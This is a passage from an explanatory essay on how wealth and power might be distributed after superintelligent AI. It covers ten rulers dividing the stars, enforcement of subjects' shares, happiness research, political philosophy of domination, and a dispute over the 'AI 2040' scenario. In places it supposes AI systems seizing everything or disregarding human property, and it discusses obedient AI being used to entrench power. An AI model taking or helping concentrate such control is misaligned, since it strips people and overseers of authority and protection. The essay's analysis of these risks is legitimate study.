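Even a perfect enforcer could preserve a bad agreement. It would enforce a maximum on everyone else's share as reliably as a minimum, and it would reserve long lives for the rulers if they had insisted on that. Forethought wants people to settle the rules only after careful reflection. It says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

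Rulers might not agree to any of this, since an AI system that can overrule a ruler has final authority over him, at least on the matters it covers. But it could also protect him from the other nine. Finnveden and colleagues note that stability appeals more to people who gain little from additional resources. A ruler who already has the lead he wants would gain little from more, so he might willingly give up some stars and some authority to make his rank permanent.

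### Whether ownership would mean anything

Without an enforcer, a subject's claim to a star might be only a line in a record that the rulers control. *On owning galaxies* argues that property always depends on power. If the head of an AI company had a superintelligent AI that obeyed him, he would be unlikely to step down just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had a stronger army and so took their gold.

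According to the post, several AI systems might respect one another's property, much as countries keep to treaties because war is expensive, but they would have no reason to respect the property of humans, who would have no part in the agreement. Similarly, the ten rulers would need to agree on who owned which stars to avoid fighting over them, but they could leave everyone else out.

In his reply, Alexander imagines AI systems that keep following written instructions, including one to obey national law. He argues that the people in charge would mostly be rich and attached to the existing order, and that nobody would have time to replace it during such rapid change. Money and property might then survive because they already existed.

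In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi points to how well property has survived attempts to abolish it. Even the Soviet Union accepted limited property rights after its first years, and communist China now has a great deal of both public ownership and capitalism. But the ten rulers would not need people to farm and trade, as those governments did.

Trammell and Patel's forecast of ever-widening inequality also depends on property. It follows almost automatically if people keep owning the capital, the law protects their ownership of whole galaxies, and nobody redistributes much, but each of these assumptions is doubtful. The commenter who worried about fearful states thinks AI systems would end up owning nearly everything, because they would know far more than human investors about which new kinds of capital to buy. Trammell and Patel's remedy, a heavy and progressive tax on capital,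 requires a government that can override the owners of galaxies, and such a government could also take the galaxies.

If AI systems seized everything, the rulers would lose their rank and their subjects would lose their stars. But as long as the AIs obey the ten rulers, weak property rights could make the rulers more relaxed about their subjects' wealth. Alexander quotes a scenario in which even the richest tycoons remain below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". A ruler in that circle might not mind a subject overtaking him in stars, since he could take them back whenever he liked. He would have less need for a ceiling on his subjects' wealth, but they would keep it only as long as he let them.

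### Which failures matter to which ruler

The table compares a ruler who wants to be at least 1,000 times as rich as each subject with one who always wants a larger ratio. Both care only about rank, measured by wealth.

| What happens | Wants at least 1,000 times as much | Wants the largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects' wealth grows faster than his | Acts when the ratio nears 1,000 | Acts from the first year |
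| Subjects' wealth grows more slowly | Doesn't mind | Welcomes it |
| Subjects become more numerous, with less each | Doesn't mind | Welcomes it |
| He could safely take back their share | Has no reason to | Takes it |
| Nobody respects property any more | Minds if he might lose his own stars | Minds if he might lose his own stars |

Under the first ruler, the subjects' main dangers are their own spending and population growth, and he has no reason to stop them from dealing with either. The commitment problem is severe from the start under the second ruler, because he gains by breaking his promise whenever he can get away with it.

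But the subjects can't rely on the first kind of ruler staying that way. Suppose each ruler has a 1% chance per century of coming to want an ever larger lead, or of losing his place to someone who does. Over 2,000 years, the chance of this happening is about 18% for any particular ruler and 87% for at least one of the ten. To protect their subjects from this, the ten would have to set up an enforcer while they were all still satisfied with the lead they had.

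## What the subjects' gains would be worth

Suppose the ten set up an enforcer and it works, so each of 8 billion subjects keeps 1.25 million stars for good. In absolute terms, they have gained more than anyone in history. But those who mostly want to outdo their neighbours might be no happier, and all the subjects would still live under ten rulers they did not choose. The ten would also hold 99.99% of everything, and might do nothing worthwhile with it.

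### Whether people enjoy wealth that everyone shares

In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin compared happiness surveys with income figures. Within the United States, richer people were more likely to call themselves very happy. But Americans overall were about as happy in 1970 as in 1946, although their average income had grown by more than half. Easterlin later pointed to Japan, where income per person rose fivefold between 1958 and 1987 while average life satisfaction hardly changed. He thought people judge their income by comparing it with other people's, so a clerk enjoys a pay rise less if every other clerk gets one too, because she then expects more from good pay.

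If comparison were all that mattered, subjects who each received the same number of stars would soon feel much as they did before.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the finding itself in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), using surveys from many more countries. They found that people in rich countries were more satisfied than people in poor ones, which would not happen if people cared only about their rank among their compatriots. Doubling income was associated with about a quarter of a standard deviation more satisfaction, whether they compared people within a country or the averages of different countries. Satisfaction also tended to rise as economies grew, though the United States was an exception. Japan's survey had changed its questions over the years, and satisfaction there rose with income during the periods when the questions stayed the same.

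Easterlin replied that happiness and income rise and fall together in booms and recessions, but not over the long run. China is one of his best cases. He and his colleagues reported in 2012 that the Chinese were no more satisfied in 2010 than in 1990, although consumption per person had risen about fourfold. Many Chinese workers lost secure state jobs in those years, and the healthcare and pensions that came with them, so growth might have made people happier if it had not made their lives less secure.

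The newest large studies mostly compare richer and poorer people at one point in time. Matthew Killingsworth (2021) used a phone app to collect 1.7 million reports from 33,391 working Americans. He found that happiness kept rising with income well beyond $75,000 a year, the level at which an earlier study had found that it levelled off. When he reanalysed the data with Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers in 2023, happiness levelled off at around $100,000 only among the least happy 15% to 20%. In 2024 he added people worth millions or billions of dollars. They were more satisfied than people earning over $500,000 a year, and the gap in satisfaction between them and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle-income and low-income people.

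But a billionaire outranks almost everyone, so his satisfaction could come from his rank rather than his wealth. The subjects would all get rich together, so the disputed trends within countries are better evidence about them than Killingsworth's millionaires are.

The subjects might also resent how far above them the rulers were. A 2025 review in *Nature* by Sommet and colleagues, which combined 168 studies with more than 11 million participants, found that people in more unequal places did not, on average, report lower well-being. But none of those places was as unequal as a society in which ten rulers were each 8 trillion times as rich as their subjects.

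### How far the surveys reach

Average income in the richest countries is roughly a hundred times that in the poorest, and nobody has observed a larger gain. The trend can't be extended much further, because people rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and those in the happiest countries already average about 7.5. If each doubling of income added half a point, five doublings, or 32 times today's income, would bring everyone there to 10. After that, the survey could not record any improvement, even if people's lives kept getting better.

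Some people are satisfied with very little. Galbraith and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,966 people in 19 small communities around the world, many of which use little money, and found an average life satisfaction of 6.8 out of 10, about the same as in many rich countries. So the subjects may gain less from their stars than from a few things those communities lack, such as modern medicine.

Surveys can't show the full value of medicine, because only living people can answer them. Suppose a woman rates every year of her life at 7. Over 80 years her ratings add up to 560, and over 1,000 years to 7,000. Even if Easterlin is completely right and wealth never raises the yearly rating, the longer life could be worth far more to her, provided she goes on wanting to live it.

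### Ranking on many scales

Robert Nozick agreed that people judge themselves by comparison. In chapter 8 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150. Everyone else can sink only one, so he thinks he is very good until the professional player Jerry West arrives. If all the villagers could play like West, none of them would be especially proud of their skill, just as nobody is proud of having thumbs.

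Giving everyone the same wealth would not stop people from ranking themselves, because they would compare something else. Nozick thought a society could best protect people's self-esteem by having "no common weighting of dimensions". Someone who is bad at chess can take pride in her singing and think singing matters more.

A rich society with a lot of free time could offer many of these scales. Suppose each subject joins 100 clubs of 100 people and has a 1% chance of being the best in each. If the chances are independent, about 63% of subjects will be the best in at least one club. This could still work if machines did everything better than people. People still play chess against each other, though computers have been able to beat the world champion since 1997.

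The rulers would make Nozick's solution harder to achieve. Everyone would know who the ten were and be affected by their decisions, so few people could treat political rank as just one scale among many. A ruler who wanted admiration might also press his subjects to value whatever he was best at.

Wealth could become a common scale again if the subjects' fortunes became very unequal. Cass discusses Adam Smith's remark that a day-labourer of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Cass imagines a very rich society where nobody takes you seriously unless you wear cashmere shirts and crocodile-leather shoes. People who couldn't afford them would lose potential friends, colleagues and marriage partners, and Cass thinks this could be objectionable even if it didn't hurt their self-respect. Similarly,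 a family with one star could be outcasts among neighbours with a million stars.

### Living at someone else's pleasure

The philosopher Philip Pettit would still worry that the subjects were unfree, even if they were all happy. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, without having to take account of the other's interests or opinions, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but he is still unfree because the master could change his mind.

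Pettit later illustrated this with Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do nearly everything she wants, but law and custom give him power over her, so she needs his goodwill. Pettit suggests testing whether people are free in his sense by asking whether they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

A subject who depends on a ruler's machines for her home and medicine is in much the same position as Nora. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a government that no longer needs people's labour and could halve the basic income of those whose politics it dislikes.

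An enforcer that no ruler could overrule would remove much of this dependence, because the ruler could no longer take a subject's stars away. But if he still made the laws, he could imprison her for criticising him, so she would still have reason to flatter him however many stars she owned.

Elizabeth Anderson would ask how the rulers and subjects treat each other. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she argues that equality should aim to end oppression and let people live together as equals, rather than to even out good and bad luck. She thinks people need enough to take part in society as equal citizens, but finds income differences above that level much less troubling in themselves. She could therefore object less to a private citizen who owns a galaxy than to a poorer man who can give everyone orders, though it would be difficult to keep the galaxy's owner from gaining that power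 too.

Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people have a complaint against being another person's inferior, separate from any complaint about how free or well off they are. A subject could do exactly as she liked for a thousand years and still have this complaint about a ruler with unequal power over her. Kolodny allows that some conditions make a hierarchy less objectionable. An employee can quit, her boss has no authority over her evenings, and both can vote. A subject would have none of these protections if the rulers made all the laws and owned every spacecraft.

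Rulers could soften the hierarchy by letting people leave for their own stars and govern themselves there. A ruler who cared only about being the richest could agree to that, but one who wanted authority over everyone could not.

Growth alone would not remove Kolodny's complaint, because being an equal citizen depends on how a person ranks relative to others. By contrast, Cass notes that growth can help people with less education by creating more good jobs, and that employers can learn to ignore qualifications that a job doesn't need.

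### Whether longer lives can make up for lower standing

Equal standing is only one of the things people want, and large gains in health and lifespan could outweigh its loss. Suppose a year under a ruler is worth a fraction *q* of a year among equals. A thousand years under him are better than 80 years among equals if 1,000*q* is greater than 80, which means *q* has to be above 8%. If a ruler left his subjects alone in their daily lives, few of them would think his existence took away more than nine tenths of the value of living.

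The trade would appeal most to people whose lives are worst now. Nearly 5 million children die before the age of five each year. A parent who has lost a child to disease might readily accept a king in return for a cure. Migrants to Qatar accept low standing for much less, though they have few good alternatives.

Very little redistribution might be enough to keep people at least as well off as they are today. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* estimates that people with no savings would need 1% of all wealth after industrial growth, and 0.0001% after growth on the scale of the solar system. In the United States, charity already redistributes about 2% of income and the government about 25%. The post warns that people who lose their jobs before the economy has grown this much may have a very bad time.

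However, the 8% calculation compares the subjects' lives with lives today. A free society with the same machines could also let people live a thousand years, and compared with that society, the subjects get no extra life in return for their lower standing. So the calculation may give subjects a reason to be glad of their medicine, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to seize power.

Rawls also thought people would value liberty more relative to wealth as they became richer. Once a society can meet everyone's basic needs, he argued, people would not accept less than equal basic liberties in return for more money. If he is right, a cure for cancer might compensate someone for having no vote, but a second million stars would not. The argument that health and long life could make up for having no vote would then be strongest early on, when the rulers have least to share.

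### What the rest of the stars could do

Even subjects who thought they had a good bargain might regret what happened to the other 99.99%. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that a future can be wonderful compared with today and still fall far short of what is possible. People tend to picture utopia as a society like ours, but with plenty of everything and without its worst faults. He thinks the step from today's world to that utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best future we could achieve.

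To show how much this could matter, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that the future would then be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Raising the chance of survival to 100% would add 20% of that 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Keeping the chance at 80% but making the future after survival as good as feasible would add 80% of the remaining 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

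In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the same series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and "near-best" if it has at least 90%. They ask how hard it would be to reach such a future without aiming for it, and compare the task to sailing to an island that may be large and close or small and remote.

What the subjects' gains would be worth depends partly on whether the value of the future is bounded, meaning it has an upper limit, or unbounded. On many bounded views, a modest share of the stars could provide most of the possible value. On an unbounded view where value rises in proportion to resources, each wasted galaxy is as great a loss as the one before.

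The table shows how much of the possible value the subjects would secure with 0.01% of the stars, or 1.25 million each. It compares this with dividing all 10²⁰ stars equally, which would give each subject 12.5 billion.

| How value grows with each person's stars | Value secured by 0.01% of the stars |
|---|---|
| Levels off, reaching half its maximum at one star | More than 99.999% |
| Levels off, reaching half its maximum at a million stars | 56% |
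| Grows with the logarithm of the number of stars | 60% |
| Grows with the square root | 1% |
| Grows in proportion | 0.01% |

The subjects' share is therefore sufficient only if value levels off early. If people can find good uses for a million stars each, the subjects already miss out on nearly half of what they could have had.

The table also assumes that the number of people is fixed. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the whole endowment could support about 10³⁵ human lives, so 0.01% could support about 10³¹. Someone who cares only about people who already exist can be content with the smaller share. But if each extra happy life makes the world better by the same amount, however many there already are, then value rises in proportion to resources, even though each person soon has enough.

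### How the rulers use what they keep

If value does rise in proportion, what the rulers do with their share matters far more than what the subjects have. Suppose the subjects use their 0.01% as well as possible, and the rulers get a fraction *f* of the best possible value from theirs. The total, as a share of the best future, is

0.0001 + 0.9999*f*

If the rulers leave their galaxies empty, *f* is 0 and the future achieves 0.01% of its potential. To make the future mostly great, they must raise *f* to about 50%. Persuading them to raise it from 10% to 11% would do a hundred times as much good as everything the subjects own.

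Rulers could also do harm. If *f* fell to about −0.0001, the harm would cancel out all the good the subjects did. On this view, the rulers could do this by spending one part in 10,000 of their share on something as bad as the best use is good, such as making vast numbers of digital minds suffer, and leaving the rest empty. Assuming that value levels off does not fully protect against this, because the value of happiness might level off while the badness of suffering kept growing.

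A ruler who cares only about rank may be easier to persuade than one with expensive tastes. He has to own the stars to be the richest, but he doesn't have to use them for himself. An art collector can lend a painting to a museum and still own it. Similarly, a ruler could let new civilizations flourish in his galaxies without falling behind anyone. But the people living there would be his tenants, and Pettit and Kolodny would have the same objections to their position as to the original subjects'.

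The rulers might also fail through ignorance. MacAskill thinks people today have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. A well-meaning ruler who filled a billion galaxies with his own idea of paradise could waste nearly all of them. MacAskill would rather aim for a society in which many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions through careful reflection. Ten rulers who answered to nobody would find it hard to create such a society without giving up some authority.

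### The dispute over *AI 2040*

In July 2026, people argued about much the same questions in response to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario with no absolute rulers. It describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt are among its six authors.

In the scenario that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes, AI takes most white-collar jobs and governments pay everyone a dividend. The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, write that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037 in the scenario. Kokotajlo says in the interview that people's material needs are nevertheless "more than met".

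The argument was about the epilogue, which covers who gets the galaxies. The team took this material out of the main text because they worried policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. In the epilogue, people receive claims to space and can sell them, so those who were rich before advanced AI can buy up other people's galaxies. Others could end up as a permanent underclass, although they would be rich by 2026 standards.

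One critic objected to treating such an underclass as acceptable, though the critic would still count humanity lucky to get this future. The critic's main claim was that cosmic inequality is inequality in lifespans rather than luxuries. People soon tire of bigger houses, but living and thinking use up energy, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. Someone with one galaxy could therefore live only about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand.

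The proportions are right, but the lifespans are very long. An American uses energy at a rate of about 10 kilowatts, counting industry and transport. If all the energy a star like the Sun gives off over its lifetime could be stored, it would supply one person at that rate for about 4 × 10³² years. Other causes of death would limit lifespans long before the energy ran out. With a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal accident each year, a person would live for a billion years on average, whether they owned one star or a galaxy.

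A digital mind could use the energy much faster, by running at high speed or growing enormously, and might then reach the limit the critic describes. Even so, the claim doesn't settle whether the inequality matters. Losing 99.9% of the years will matter to someone who thinks every year counts equally, but not to someone who thinks a life's value levels off after a trillion years.

The critic also argued that poor people in rich countries still die of poverty, for example when they can't afford medicine, and that people in a richer world could die because they can't afford new treatments. This could happen to the subjects if a treatment is scarce or the rulers reserve it for themselves. If machines can make it cheaply for everyone, a person with a million stars should be able to afford it.

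Another objection was that the epilogue could do harm before any of it came true. If people believe that their wealth when advanced AI arrives will fix their share of the universe, they have a reason to get rich quickly, take reckless risks and oppose safety rules that might slow them down. Would-be rulers who believed the same would have an even stronger reason to hurry.

Some readers doubted that the rich would end up with so much. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one noted that each person's claim would cover roughly a ten-billionth of everything within reach, and doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. A rough calculation gives this some support. World wealth was about $450 trillion in 2022, and according to a footnote in the scenario, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold in the 2030s. Even if the rich owned all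 of that wealth and spent it all on claims, they could pay each of 8 billion people only about $11 million, or seven years of the dividend at its 2035 level.

Many people might still accept that. In the 1990s, Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who ended up controlling the companies.

The same reader worried about giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. The scenario forbids slavery and torture, but the reader thought a lot of possible value would still be wasted. This is like the worry about the rulers' share, except that millions of ordinary owners would be wasting the value. Another commenter answered that letting people live as they like has worked better than fighting over whose values should win, and that few communities would keep the same dogmas for more than a few hundred or a few thousand years.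 Replying to a related criticism, one author said that in practice people should mostly leave these problems to advanced AI systems by then. He agreed that making the systems wise enough might be very difficult.

The critic offered two ways to avoid a permanent underclass. One was for governments to leave most of space unclaimed for now and distribute it in stages, starting with everything within 1,000 light years. That would keep options open, as MacAskill wants, but the first stage would include only very roughly 10 million stars, or one for every 800 people. Anyone who had made many copies of himself in the meantime would also get more in each later stage, unless the rules counted the copies as one person.

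The other idea was to forbid people to sell, lease or borrow against their share, the way many countries forbid the sale of organs. This would stop a subject from losing everything through one bad decision. It would also stop subjects from buying up other people's stars and overtaking a ruler, so even a ruler who cared only about staying first could support it.
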